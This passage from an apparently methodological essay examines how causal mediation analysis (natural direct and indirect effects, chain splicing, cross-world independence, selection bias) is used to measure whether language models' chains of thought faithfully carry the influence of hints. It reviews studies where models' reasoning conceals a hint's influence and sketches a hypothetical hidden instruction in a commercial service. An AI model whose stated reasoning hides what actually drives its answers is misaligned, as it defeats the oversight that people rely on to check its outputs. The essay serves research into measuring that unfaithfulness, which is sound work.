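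A similar problem affects their finding that the indirect effect shrinks as arithmetic problems get longer. For ChatGPT, it falls from about 66 points on two-step problems to 25 on seven-step problems, and for Llama-3-70B, from 67 to zero. They conclude that models are less faithful to longer chains. But models usually solve fewer long problems even without a swap, which limits how much accuracy a swap can remove.

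The experiment lacks a run that pairs the rewritten question with its own chain, so nobody can compute the total effect or the interaction. The run would have taken little extra work, since the model had already written the chain. If GPT-4 was as accurate on the rewritten StrategyQA questions as on the originals, its total effect would be 87 points. The NDE and the NIE add up to 62, which would leave 25 for the interaction. This is a rough guess, because on the causal test three of the four measured effects are larger than would be possible under the same assumption.

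### Whose chain counts as natural

Paul and colleagues also use "natural" and "controlled" in their own sense. They call an effect natural when the tested model wrote the chains, and controlled when GPT-4 wrote them. They used GPT-4's chains for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, which they did not expect to write plausible chains.

Changing the question while keeping a GPT-4 chain fixed gives roughly Pearl's controlled direct effect, except that the fixed chain differs from item to item. The paper's "controlled indirect effect" compares a model's answers to the same question after two different GPT-4 chains, so it measures the effect of the chain on the answer. Pearl defines no equivalent.

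ChatGPT appears in both sets of results, so we can see how much the choice of writer matters:

| Dataset | Indirect, own chains | Indirect, GPT-4's chains | Direct, own chains | Direct, GPT-4's chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 57.8 | 1.0 | 16.6 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 4.6 | 27.4 | 10.8 |

On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect is larger than its direct effect when it is given its own chains, but smaller when it is given GPT-4's. This may be partly because GPT-4's chains were sometimes wrong. A manual check found 94% of them correct on StrategyQA, 82% on GSM8K and 65% on the causal test. Across the twelve models that were given GPT-4's chains, the indirect effect on GSM8K ranged from 1.4 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 62.6 for GPT-3.5-Instruct. Paul and colleagues then used an indirect effect of this kind as a training signal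 for smaller models.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Zaman and Srivastava measured the NDE and the NIE as Pearl defines them, with the probability of the hinted option as the outcome. They used three kinds of hint to prompt each model to pick an option it had not originally chosen: the professor hint, a metadata hint that placed the suggested answer in XML tags, and a black-squares hint. For the last, they put black squares next to the correct options in four worked examples and next to the suggested option in the question itself.

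The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b on StrategyQA and on two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. They then repeated the StrategyQA and OpenbookQA tests with Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B.

The models always chose the most probable token, so they wrote one chain of thought per question, and Zaman and Srivastava averaged the effects over questions. They computed a 95% interval for each average by bootstrapping, which means resampling their data 10,000 times and recomputing the average each time. The intervals therefore reflect which questions were in the set, but not how much the effects would vary if the model wrote a different chain for the same question.

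Under the professor hint, the natural indirect effect was positive for all three smaller models on all three datasets, and no interval included zero. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model. For gemma-3-4b, the direct effect was clearly larger on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while for Llama-3-8B, the indirect effect was larger on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The pattern was more regular for the other two hints, with the metadata hint working mostly directly and the black squares mostly through the chain of thought.

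Zaman and Srivastava explain this by the form of the hints. Metadata gives the answer away, so the model can adopt it and justify it afterwards, whereas the squares are subtle enough to influence the reasoning along the way. This is plausible, but the hints also differed enormously in how often they worked. Out of 500 OpenbookQA questions, they switched the following numbers of answers:

| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
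|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 292 | 488 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 36 | 39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 179 | 368 | 45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 488 | 6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 | 156 | 65 |

For most of these models, then, the hint that works mainly through the chain hardly works at all.

One example from the paper shows how a hint can influence a chain of thought that never mentions it. The question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without the hint, the model (either Llama or Gemma; the paper doesn't specify which) reasoned that the path must be complete and answered "closed". When metadata pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and concluded that it must be open. This second chain would probably lead to the same wrong answer if it were placed after the question without the metadata.

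But the chain also ends by stating that answer, like the other chains the paper prints. A model can have a large NIE just by repeating this conclusion, whatever the earlier steps contribute. Separating the effect of those steps from that of the conclusion would require cutting the chain before the conclusion. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this by moving hinted chains to the unhinted question a few sentences at a time, and reports that the probability of the hinted answer usually rises gradually.

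The strangest result came from Qwen-3-32B, whose NIE under the metadata hint was negative on both datasets. The chains it wrote with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely than its ordinary chains did. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that reasoning models' chains may work against such hints. Even so, the hint switched 156 of 500 answers on OpenbookQA. The negative effect also can't be very large in absolute terms, because the hinted option was never the model's first choice, so its probability started below one half and could fall only to zero.

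The indirect effect exceeded the direct effect more often when measured on the summed probability of the other options. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that chains can suppress alternatives as well as promote the hinted answer. But the two analyses can differ only if probability moves between the option letters and other tokens, because otherwise any loss for the alternatives would be an equal gain for the hinted option. Some of the apparent suppression might therefore mean that the model was less likely to answer with a letter after a spliced chain.

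Zaman and Srivastava must also have done the fourth run, since each model answered the hinted question after its own chain. They report only the natural direct and indirect effects, so readers can't tell how much of the total effect is interaction.

### Which runs entered the analysis

To test whether a chain can carry a hint without mentioning it, Zaman and Srivastava restricted the mediation analysis to chains that don't mention the hint. Elsewhere in the paper, they use a second language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether a chain contains an admission that the model was influenced. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 80 of 100 chains, but most of the matches were chains with no admission. The annotators agreed with only 36% of the admissions it reported, and it found only 31% of the ones they had identified.

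The mediation analysis seems to have used a simpler filter than the judge. Under the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava leave out Qwen-3-32B on OpenbookQA because "no CoTs omit hint-related words", but the judge had classed 55 of the model's 84 switched answers on that dataset as not admitting the hint. A search for words such as "Stanford" and "professor" would explain the difference. If so, the judge's errors don't affect the NDE and NIE, although a word search can also make errors, such as missing a chain that defers to "the expert".

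The paper does not say whether the answer also had to switch to the hinted option. This matters for the black squares, because requiring a switch would leave at most six OpenbookQA runs for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Edits with a known consequence

A spliced chain may contain an argument that nobody can score, which makes it hard to tell how the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this by having models fill in a structure that determines the answer by a fixed rule. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum. In another, it traces the variables of a short program line by line, and the output follows from the trace. The researchers edited an item without changing the question, then checked whether the model gave the answer that the edited structure implies.

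The main result compares how often a model's answer agrees with its own structure to how often it agrees both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second rate is around 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The paper concludes that models treat such structures as influential context but don't reliably derive their answers from them.

However, the second rate can never exceed the first, because it requires the model to pass an additional check. Falcon-3 3B agreed with its structure 85% of the time on the fact-checking task, both before and after the edit, but still shows a gap of ten points because it failed on different items each time. It is more informative to compare agreement before the edit with agreement after it. Averaged over the paper's twelve models, the rates are:

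| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading with a rubric | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Checking facts with sub-questions | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Checking statements against a table | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Tracing a program | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

On this comparison, the edits reduced agreement only slightly in grading, and models followed edited table queries more often than their own. The clearest failure was in tracing programs, and it got worse with model size in the Qwen family. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer that matched its own trace 74% of the time but matched the edited trace only 17% of the time. It could presumably work out the output from the program, which was still in the prompt.

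The researchers then had models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, and the gap mostly fell below 0.03. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty applying the rule, although they think the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace in the program-tracing task. The tool also removes almost all of the direct arrow in the causal graph, because the question can influence the answer only by changing what the model passes to the tool. A small gap is therefore partly a consequence of the design. Stronger instructions to trust the structure raised Qwen-3 8B's rate of agreeing both times from 0.52 to 0.63 in grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking.

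Like other editing experiments, this one measures the chain's own effect on the answer rather than a natural indirect effect, as do several more from 2026. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, models included an expected element, such as Einstein, in over 99% of their ordinary answers. When the reasoning contained an extreme instruction to leave that element out, DeepSeek-R1 still included it in about 26% of cases, and the Qwen models in fewer than 15%. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) defines a "CoT Mediation Index" but computes it by replacing hidden states at the chain's tokens, so it isn't a natural indirect effect of the text either.

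*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) adds a control that could also be used in splicing experiments. Altered reasoning flipped 36.3% of one medical vision-language model's answers and 55.9% of another's, while paraphrases with the same clinical meaning flipped only 1.7% and 2.8%. A comparable control for hints would replace the plain chain with a second chain sampled for the same plain question. An NIE would then be judged against any change in answers that this replacement produced.

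### Keeping only some of the runs

Many studies of hints analyse only runs in which the hint worked, the chain kept quiet about it, or the answer was right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out what the last of these choices does to a result. Let $C$ be 1 when the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise (here $C$ is not a chain), and let $A$ be 1 when its answer changes as it should after an intervention. The average of $A$ over the correct runs differs from its average over all runs by

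$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{E[C]} - E[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}.$$

This is algebra and requires no causal assumptions. It also holds if $A$ is the change in probability when the chain is swapped and $C$ marks the runs someone kept. Selection introduces no bias when the effect is uncorrelated with being kept. For a given nonzero covariance, the bias is larger when fewer runs are kept.

Pan and Pan tested four models on arithmetic problems whose right answers can be computed by a program, both before and after an intermediate value is changed. They gave the model the changed version as a separate problem. GLM-5.3 responded correctly to the change in 50.7% of 1,000 cases, and in 58.1% of the cases where it had also solved the original, a gap of 7.4 points. The gaps for the other three models were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smallest gaps include zero.

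One obvious cause of the gap is difficulty, since a model that can solve a problem can often solve a slightly changed version too. For GLM-5.3, differences in the number of operations account for 42.8% of the gap, although Pan and Pan present this share as descriptive. They also describe a less obvious mechanism, which arises because a model can reach the right answer either by following its chain or by taking a shortcut. Among correct answers, runs that didn't rely on the chain are especially likely to have used a shortcut, even if chain reliance and shortcut use are unrelated across all runs. Pan and Pan detected no shortcuts in their main runs, so their data don't show this second mechanism.

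For hints, the direction of the error depends on the rule for selecting runs. In the earlier numerical example, supportive chains make up 10% of the plain question's chains and 70% of the hinted question's, the NDE is 0.235, and the NIE is 0.21. Suppose an experimenter draws many pairs of plain and hinted runs and keeps only the pairs in which the answer switches from A to B. Out of every 100 hinted runs, an average of 66.5 answer B with a supportive chain and 7.5 answer B with a default chain, so supportive chains make up 90% of the hinted runs that answer B. They make up 6.6% of the plain runs that answer A. Splicing the chains from the selected runs therefore gives an NIE of $0.35 \times (0.899 - 0.066) = 0.29$, which is higher than the actual 0.21.

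The effect of keeping only chains that don't mention the hint depends on which chains mention it. Suppose first that 40 of the 70 supportive chains do, because they defer to the professor, and none of the default chains do. Then suppose that 20 of the 30 default chains mention the professor in order to disagree, and none of the supportive ones do:

| Runs kept | Supportive share, plain | Supportive share, hinted | NDE | NIE | Total effect |
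|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 10% | 70% | 0.235 | 0.21 | 0.655 |
| hint unmentioned, deferring chains removed | 10% | 50% | 0.235 | 0.14 | 0.515 |
| hint unmentioned, disagreeing chains removed | 10% | 87.5% | 0.235 | 0.27 | 0.778 |
| answer switches from A to B | 6.6% | 89.9% | 0.223 | 0.29 | 0.806 |
| both answers are A, the correct option | 6.6% | 13.5% | 0.223 | 0.02 | 0.271 |

The model and the hint are the same in every row, yet the NIE ranges from 0.02 to 0.29. The NDE barely changes because it uses only the plain question's chains. With real questions it would change too, because some are more susceptible to hints than others. If the hint had no effect on half of the questions and had the first row's effects on the other half, the NDE over all questions would be about 0.12. A sample of switched answers would come almost entirely from the susceptible half, so its NDE would be nearly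 twice as large.

At temperature zero, each question has only one chain, so choosing runs by their chains means choosing questions. The NIE that Zaman and Srivastava report is therefore a genuine average effect for the questions whose hinted chains omit the hint words. It supports their claim that such chains can carry a hint, but it doesn't measure how much of the hint's effect goes through the chain in general.

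*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) combines several of these rules. The study takes 40 chains of thought that R1-14B wrote for medical questions with a misleading cue, places them after the same questions without the cue, and samples the answer 30 times at each of several cut points. Each chain had to omit the cue and lead to the misleading answer, and the cue had to raise the rate of that answer by more than 0.2. This selection suits the study's aim of finding where in the text the cue's influence builds up, but using it to estimate the average indirect effect of a misleading cue would greatly overstate that effect.

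Some questions also meet the last requirement by chance, because the researchers estimated each rate from ten samples. If a model gave the misleading answer 30% of the time with or without the cue, the two estimates would still differ by more than 0.2 in the required direction about 11% of the time. Anyone who reused the original twenty samples would report an effect on those questions, even though fresh samples would show none.

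*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests whether a hint's total effect depends on how likely the model was to give the answer without it. Its test of negative hints, in which a professor thinks the answer is not X, keeps all 800 pairs of question and target option, with 200 hinted trials for each. The hint lowered the log-odds of the target by 3.1 on average in a Qwen model. In a Gemma model, the drop grew from 1.33 for targets that started at a probability of 0.2 to 1.76 for those that started at 0.8. Noise in the unhinted trials could create such a trend, because an option that came up unusually often without the hint will seem to lose more when the hint is added. The researchers therefore split the unhinted trials, using one part to estimate the starting probability and the other as the baseline for the change, and the trend remained.

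## Cross-world counterfactuals and why a language model can be rerun

Medical researchers can rarely do the equivalent of a splice with patients. In Pearl's aspirin example, they could learn how much aspirin a patient takes without the drug by leaving the patient untreated, but then they wouldn't see how the same patient responds to the drug. Robins and colleagues call quantities like $Y(q, C(q^*))$ cross-world counterfactuals because they involve two values of the same cause, which no single subject can receive at once.

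Randomizing patients into two groups doesn't solve the problem. The untreated group shows how much aspirin people take without the drug, and the treated group shows how people on the drug fare at each level of aspirin. Neither group shows whether the people who would take aspirin without the drug are also the people for whom aspirin makes the drug work. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, point out that neither experimental nor observational data contain information about this dependence.

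### Four assumptions and the mediation formula

Researchers therefore have to rely on assumptions. Nabi and Benkeser list four that are sufficient together. In the version for language models below, $Q$, $C$ and $Y$ are the question, chain and answer in an ordinary run.

1. Consistency: if $Q = q$, then $C = C(q)$, and if also $C = c$, then $Y = Y(q, c)$.
2. Positivity: both questions occur, and every chain has some chance of appearing after either of them.
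3. No confounding within one world: which question a run gets is independent of $C(q)$ and $Y(q, c)$, and among runs on $q$, $Y(q, c)$ is independent of $C(q)$.
4. Cross-world independence: $Y(q, c)$ is independent of $C(q^*)$ for every text $c$.

The mediation formula follows in five lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(q, C(q^*))] &= \sum_c E[Y(q, C(q^*)) \mid C(q^*) = c]\; P(C(q^*) = c) \\
&= \sum_c E[Y(q, c) \mid C(q^*) = c]\; P(C(q^*) = c) \\
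&= \sum_c E[Y(q, c)]\; P(C(q^*) = c) \\
&= \sum_c E[Y(q, c) \mid Q = q, C(q) = c]\; P(C(q^*) = c \mid Q = q^*) \\
&= \sum_c E[Y \mid Q = q, C = c]\; P(C = c \mid Q = q^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the average according to which chain the model writes for $q^*$. The second replaces $C(q^*)$ with $c$, since the two are the same text in those cases. The third drops the condition $C(q^*) = c$, which requires cross-world independence. The fourth assumes no confounding within one world and needs positivity so that the conditional averages exist. The fifth uses consistency to replace potential outcomes with quantities observed in ordinary runs. Subtracting the average answer to the plain question gives the NDE. Exchanging $q$ and $q^*$ in the formula gives the corresponding term of the NIE.

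*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) and *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) both note that different effects need different forms of positivity. A controlled direct effect needs only its one chosen text to be possible after both questions. The NDE needs every chain that the plain question produces to be possible after the hinted question too. A language model's final layer gives every token some probability, but Chatzi and colleagues note that samplers commonly discard all but the most likely tokens, which makes most texts impossible. Even if the sampler kept every token, a particular chain of 500 tokens would practically never appear twice in a log of ordinary runs.

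A splice avoids the problem because the experimenter supplies the chain. It directly measures the term $E[Y(q, c)]$ in the third line, so the fourth line and its assumptions aren't needed. The third line still depends on cross-world independence.

### Pearl's models and Robins's models

Pearl derives cross-world independence from the way he models causes. In his structural models, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it:

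$$C = f_C(Q, \varepsilon_C), \qquad Y = f_Y(Q, C, \varepsilon_Y).$$

A subject keeps the same error terms whatever the experimenter does. For fixed $q$, $q^*$ and $c$, $C(q^*) = f_C(q^*, \varepsilon_C)$ depends only on $\varepsilon_C$, and $Y(q, c) = f_Y(q, c, \varepsilon_Y)$ depends only on $\varepsilon_Y$. If the two errors are independent, then $C(q^*)$ and $Y(q, c)$ are also independent, even when $q$ and $q^*$ differ.

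Robins's models have weaker assumptions. They require $Y(q, c)$ to be independent of $C(q)$, where the question is the same in both, but do not require $Y(q, c)$ to be independent of $C(q^*)$. Steen and Vansteelandt therefore contrast these "single world" models with Pearl's "multiple worlds" models. Proponents of the two kinds of model can draw the same graph with three nodes and three arrows and disagree about whether it determines the natural effects. According to Robins and colleagues, the claim that such a graph is correct is neither true nor false until its author specifies which kind of model it represents.

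The main argument for the weaker models is that experiments can test them. Researchers randomize both the cause and the mediator in a four-arm trial, then compare the outcomes with those from a trial that randomized only the cause. If the outcomes differ for the same values of cause and mediator, there was confounding. No such trial tests the cross-world assumption, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls "fundamentally metaphysical". Some researchers have responded by redefining the effects to avoid cross-world quantities.

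Defenders of Pearl's models can reply that people do ask cross-world questions, such as the manufacturer's question about what its drug would do if it didn't cause headaches, and that answering them requires some assumptions. They have also argued that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies Robins's assumptions but violates Pearl's.

Without cross-world independence, the data still limit the answer to a range. For an outcome that is either B or not B, the bounds are

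$$\sum_c \max\{0,\; P(C(q^*) = c) + P(Y(q, c) = B) - 1\} \;\le\; P(Y(q, C(q^*)) = B) \;\le\; \sum_c \min\{P(C(q^*) = c),\; P(Y(q, c) = B)\}.$$

These bounds hold because two events can't occur together more often than the rarer of them, and must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1. In the earlier example with supportive and default chains, the plain question leads to a supportive chain 10% of the time, and the hinted question leads to B with probability 0.95 after a supportive chain and 0.25 after a default one. The probability of B in the spliced run is therefore between 0.20 and 0.35, so the NDE is between 0.115 and 0.265, and the formula gives 0.235. The NIE is between 0.015 and 0.365, and the formula gives 0.21.

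The true value can't lie outside these bounds, but there isn't always a model consistent with the data that reaches each end. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) makes this correction to Robins and colleagues, who describe the bounds as sharp, meaning that both ends are attainable.

### River blindness

Robins and colleagues use two hypothetical studies of ivermectin, a drug against river blindness, to answer the charge that no realistic process separates the two kinds of model. In the first, researchers randomly assign people to ivermectin or a placebo. In the second, they observe people outside the trial, who can buy ivermectin in local shops.

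Ivermectin damages some patients' sight, because larvae dying in the eye can provoke an excessive immune response. The trial therefore has a clinic that offers immune-suppressing drugs, which people outside the trial can't get. A fire later destroys the clinic's records, leaving the analyst with three variables: which study a person was in (the cause), whether they took ivermectin (the mediator) and whether they had poor vision nine months later (the outcome).

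Some people are more inclined than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this inclination affects who takes ivermectin, but it has no other effect on vision because no further treatment is available. Inside the trial, ivermectin is given at random, but the inclination affects who accepts immune suppressants and therefore who keeps their sight. Neither study shows any confounding, because the inclination doesn't affect both the mediator and the outcome by separate routes in either one.

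But the natural direct effect of being in the trial combines the two studies. It is the effect of having the clinic when people take ivermectin as they would outside the trial. Suppose half the people are inclined to accept care, and outside the trial they all take ivermectin while nobody else does. Suppose also that poor vision affects 60% of people without ivermectin, 50% of those who take it without immune suppressants, and 10% of those who have access to both and accept them:

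| | Share with poor vision |
|---|---|
| Outside the trial | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55 |
| Same ivermectin use, with the clinic: true value | 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35 |
| Same ivermectin use, with the clinic: mediation formula | 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45 |

The clinic reduces poor vision by 20 percentage points, but the formula gives 10. The formula uses the average for everyone who received ivermectin in the trial, which is 30% because only half of them would accept immune suppressants. But the people who would choose to take ivermectin are the same people who would use the clinic.

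A trial with all four combinations of clinic and ivermectin wouldn't reveal the error, because it would find the same rates as the original studies, with poor vision in 60% and 50% of people without the clinic and in 60% and 30% with it. The bounds include the true value, but they run from a 45-point reduction to a 25-point increase, so they don't show that the clinic helps. Researchers could expose the error only by experimenting on something other than the three variables, for example by opening the clinic to people outside the trial after they had decided about ivermectin.

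Andrews and Didelez (2020) admit in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that such cases are hard to imagine, but they construct another one about knee replacement. They posit a genetic marker that slows walking unless a surgeon replaces the knee, and that makes scars heal badly after surgery. The marker would affect walking speed only without surgery and quality of life only with it, so again no single world would show confounding.

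### Running the model twice

Robins and colleagues also describe an experiment that would observe the cross-world quantity directly. Researchers would put a subject in the reference condition, record the mediator, and then put the same subject in the other condition with the mediator set to the recorded value. Robins and colleagues consider this "usually not possible", except in the rare cases where a crossover trial is valid. Andrews and Didelez explain that everything about the subject would have to return to its original state before the second condition began.

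A splice carries out the cross-world experiment by copying the chain of thought from one run of the model into a second run. The program clears the context between runs and the model's weights don't change, so the first run can affect the second only through the copied chain.

We can also derive cross-world independence from the way the model generates text. Let $\theta$ be the fixed weights, and let $U_C$ and $U_Y$ be the random numbers that the sampler uses for the chain and the answer. Then

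$$C(q^*) = g_\theta(q^*, U_C), \qquad Y(q, c) = h_\theta(q, c, U_Y).$$

If the program draws $U_C$ and $U_Y$ separately, they are independent, and so are $C(q^*)$ and $Y(q, c)$ for any two questions and any text $c$. This has the form of Pearl's structural model. For patients, though, the error terms include unknown traits such as the inclination to accept care, while for the model they contain nothing but the sampler's random numbers. The hidden state adds no further randomness because the text determines it, though sharing it between the reasoning and the answer raises other difficulties. The mediation formula becomes

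$$E[Y(q, C(q^*))] = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid q^*)\; E_\theta[Y \mid q, c].$$

We can estimate this sum by averaging over a sample of spliced runs, without adding up terms for all possible texts. The argument is even simpler if the outcome is the probability of B rather than a sampled answer, because $Y(q, c)$ is then a fixed number for each text and is therefore independent of every random variable.

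For one model and one question, the model's knowledge is constant, so it can't make the chain and the answer vary together as the inclination to accept care can. This is true even though limited knowledge of temple mounds may lead to both an indecisive chain and an answer that relies too much on the professor.

Questions do vary, and pooling them can make the formula give the wrong result. Suppose that on unfamiliar questions, 40% of plain chains support B, and the hinted model answers B with probability 1 after a supportive chain and 0.2 after any other. On familiar questions, no plain chain supports B, and the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0. If half the questions are of each type, splicing each chain after its own question gives B an average probability of 0.26. Pooling the questions first gives 20% supportive chains and average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, from which the formula gives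 0.20. Steen and Vansteelandt describe the general problem, which is that the size of an indirect effect depends on whether the subjects whose mediator changes most are also those whose outcome is most sensitive to it. Splicing within each question and then averaging accounts for this.

This argument may not have been published for chains of thought, but parts of it have. *CASE* (2026) describes generation as the same two steps, with one distribution for the chain given the instruction and another for the answer given the instruction and the chain. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, so there is no unmeasured cause comparable to a patient trait. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) shows that the absence of mediator–outcome confounding "holds by construction" in a network where every path from input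 to output passes through a layer of concepts.

Others have run the experiment on different systems. The simulation software *lepidoptera* (2026) computes the direct effect of income on heart disease for 5,000 simulated people. It simulates them at a low income, records their smoking and diet, and then simulates them at a high income with those habits held fixed. Mahale does something similar with simulated AI agents, changing one step and keeping all later steps the same. Chatzi and colleagues come closest because they use a real language model. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, switched a person's sex, and regenerated the income while keeping every other attribute that came before it. After the switch, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

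*Symmetries and Causality* (2026) derives the mediation formula without counterfactuals, using probability kernels, which are rules that assign each input a distribution over outputs. The paper expresses doubt that counterfactuals are meaningful if no experiment can identify them. Kernels are enough for average effects in a language model, because the formula needs only $p_\theta(c \mid q^*)$ and $p_\theta(y \mid q, c)$.

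### Shared seeds and hidden instructions

The derivation requires the chain and the answer to use separate random numbers. Suppose a bug resets the random number generator before the answer, so that one number $U$, uniform between 0 and 1, decides both. In the running example, let the plain chain support B when $U$ is below 0.1, and let the answer be B when $U$ is below the probability of B given the question and chain. The hinted question with the plain question's chain then gives B with probability 0.25 instead of 0.320. The plain question with its own chain gives B with probability 0.10 instead of 0.085, so the NDE is 0.15 instead of 0.235.

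This fault is easy to detect, unlike the confounding in the ivermectin studies. In plain runs, B would follow every supportive chain, but if the experimenter supplied such a chain and drew a fresh random number, B would follow only 40% of the time. Scoring the probability of B instead of sampling the answer removes the fault. Using the same seed for the two questions is harmless as long as the chain and the answer within each run use separate random numbers. It makes $C(q)$ and $C(q^*)$ more alike without changing any average, and simulation researchers do it deliberately to reduce noise.

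If a program takes all its random numbers from one stream, $Y(q, c)$ is not strictly independent of $C(q^*)$. When $c$ has 50 tokens, the answer starts with the 51st number, which a longer chain would have used. The formula still holds because its third line requires only that $Y(q, c)$ have its usual average in the runs where the chain is exactly $c$, and in those runs the chain used only the first 50 numbers. This is a small example of a point Andrews and Didelez stress, that cross-world independence is sufficient for the formula but not necessary.

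Hidden instructions are a more serious threat. A commercial service might add a secret instruction to one session in ten: "Argue for the less popular option unless the user cites an expert. If they do, answer exactly as your reasoning concludes." Suppose plain chains support B in exactly these sessions. With the hint, the instructed sessions always answer B after a supportive chain and never after a default one. The other sessions answer B about 94.4% of the time after a supportive chain and 27.8% after a default one, so the averages over all sessions are still 0.95 and 0.25.

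This reproduces the river-blindness problem in a language model. The instruction affects the chain only when the hint is absent, and it affects the answer after a given chain only when the hint is present. If the experimenter takes the chain from one session and splices it into another, the probability of B is 0.32, as the formula predicts. If the model produces the chain and the answer under the same instruction, the probability is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.278 = 0.35$, the upper end of the bounds. Ordinary users get their chain and their answer in the same session, so 0.35 is the right figure for the service as a whole. A service that randomly assigned sessions to different versions of its model could cause the same error.

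An experimenter who knows the instruction can apply the formula separately to sessions with and without it, then average the results. Pearl's theorem allows this for any such background variable. With an open-weight model, the experimenter writes the whole context, so the problem doesn't arise.

### Averages and single runs

As long as the chain and the answer have separate random numbers, average effects depend only on the probabilities that the network assigns to tokens. Effects on a single run also depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose a model answered A to the plain question, and we ask whether that run would have ended in B if the hint had been there. To answer, we have to rerun the model with the hint added to the question and the same random numbers.

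Inverse-transform sampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability. It then draws a single random number uniformly from the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Both methods pick each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

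Take a fixed chain and three options, A, B and D, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 under the plain question and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the hinted one. The hint raises the probability of B by 0.3 whichever sampler the program uses. For a run that answered A to the plain question, the answers with the hint would be:

| Sampler | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-transform, options in the order A, B, D | 50% | 50% | 0% |
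| Inverse-transform, options in the order A, D, B | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gumbel-max | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| Fresh random numbers | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Changing only the order of the options completely changes the answer to our question. In the second row, a hint pointing to B would have moved this run to D half the time and never to B.

Chatzi and colleagues choose Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability, which means the original token can be replaced only by one whose probability has grown proportionally more. They acknowledge a critique that the suitability of this property depends on the application. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose, here from 30% to 50%.

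For people, the choice between causal models that fit the same data is arbitrary. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a patient, Alice, who had a health score of 5 after a dose of 4. One of his models keeps patients in the same order of health at every dose, which would give Alice a score of about 6.9 at a dose of 6. Another reverses the order and gives her 12.6. Both fit every possible randomized trial equally well. For a language model, we can look up which sampler the program uses, so a single run has a definite counterfactual answer relative to that program, although this answer isn't a fact about the network.

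Reusing the seed is not always enough to replay a run, because changing the length of the text can change which random number goes to which token. Chatzi and colleagues save the random number generator's state at every step. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) instead infers random numbers that could have produced an observed text, which also works when nobody saved the original numbers.

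Even with only the text, we can bound the probability of a counterfactual answer. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (Zhou and Sun, 2026) derives such bounds for cases where a complete record exists and the error terms are independent. Suppose the hinted model in the running example wrote a supportive chain and answered B. After such a chain, the probability of B is 0.95 with the hint and 0.40 without it. The method implies a probability between 37% and 42% that the model would still have answered B in this run if the experimenter had removed the hint and kept the chain. With only two possible answers, inverse-transform and Gumbel-max sampling agree, and both give 42%.

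Comparing one recorded run with new runs that use fresh random numbers is also a mistake. Mahale shows this with an artificial four-step agent whose first step doesn't influence the outcome. Redrawing the first step and rerunning everything after it also redraws the second step, which is decisive. This lowers the expected outcome by 0.50 from the recorded run, the same amount as redrawing from the second step. With the original random numbers, the first step's effect is zero.

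Even when two runs use the same random numbers, their tokens match only for a while. Mahale compared pairs of artificial token distributions that differed by 18 percentage points of probability in total. The best possible way of sharing randomness makes the two sampled tokens match 82% of the time. Inverse-transform sampling with a shared random number made them match between 0.4% and 63% of the time, with the lowest rates at large vocabularies.

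The computation may not be repeatable either. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then began to diverge because the arithmetic depended slightly on how many other requests the server was processing. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 completions were identical. When such software isn't used, Mahale recommends replaying runs with nothing changed and not reporting any effect smaller than the differences that appear.

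## Interventional and separable effects

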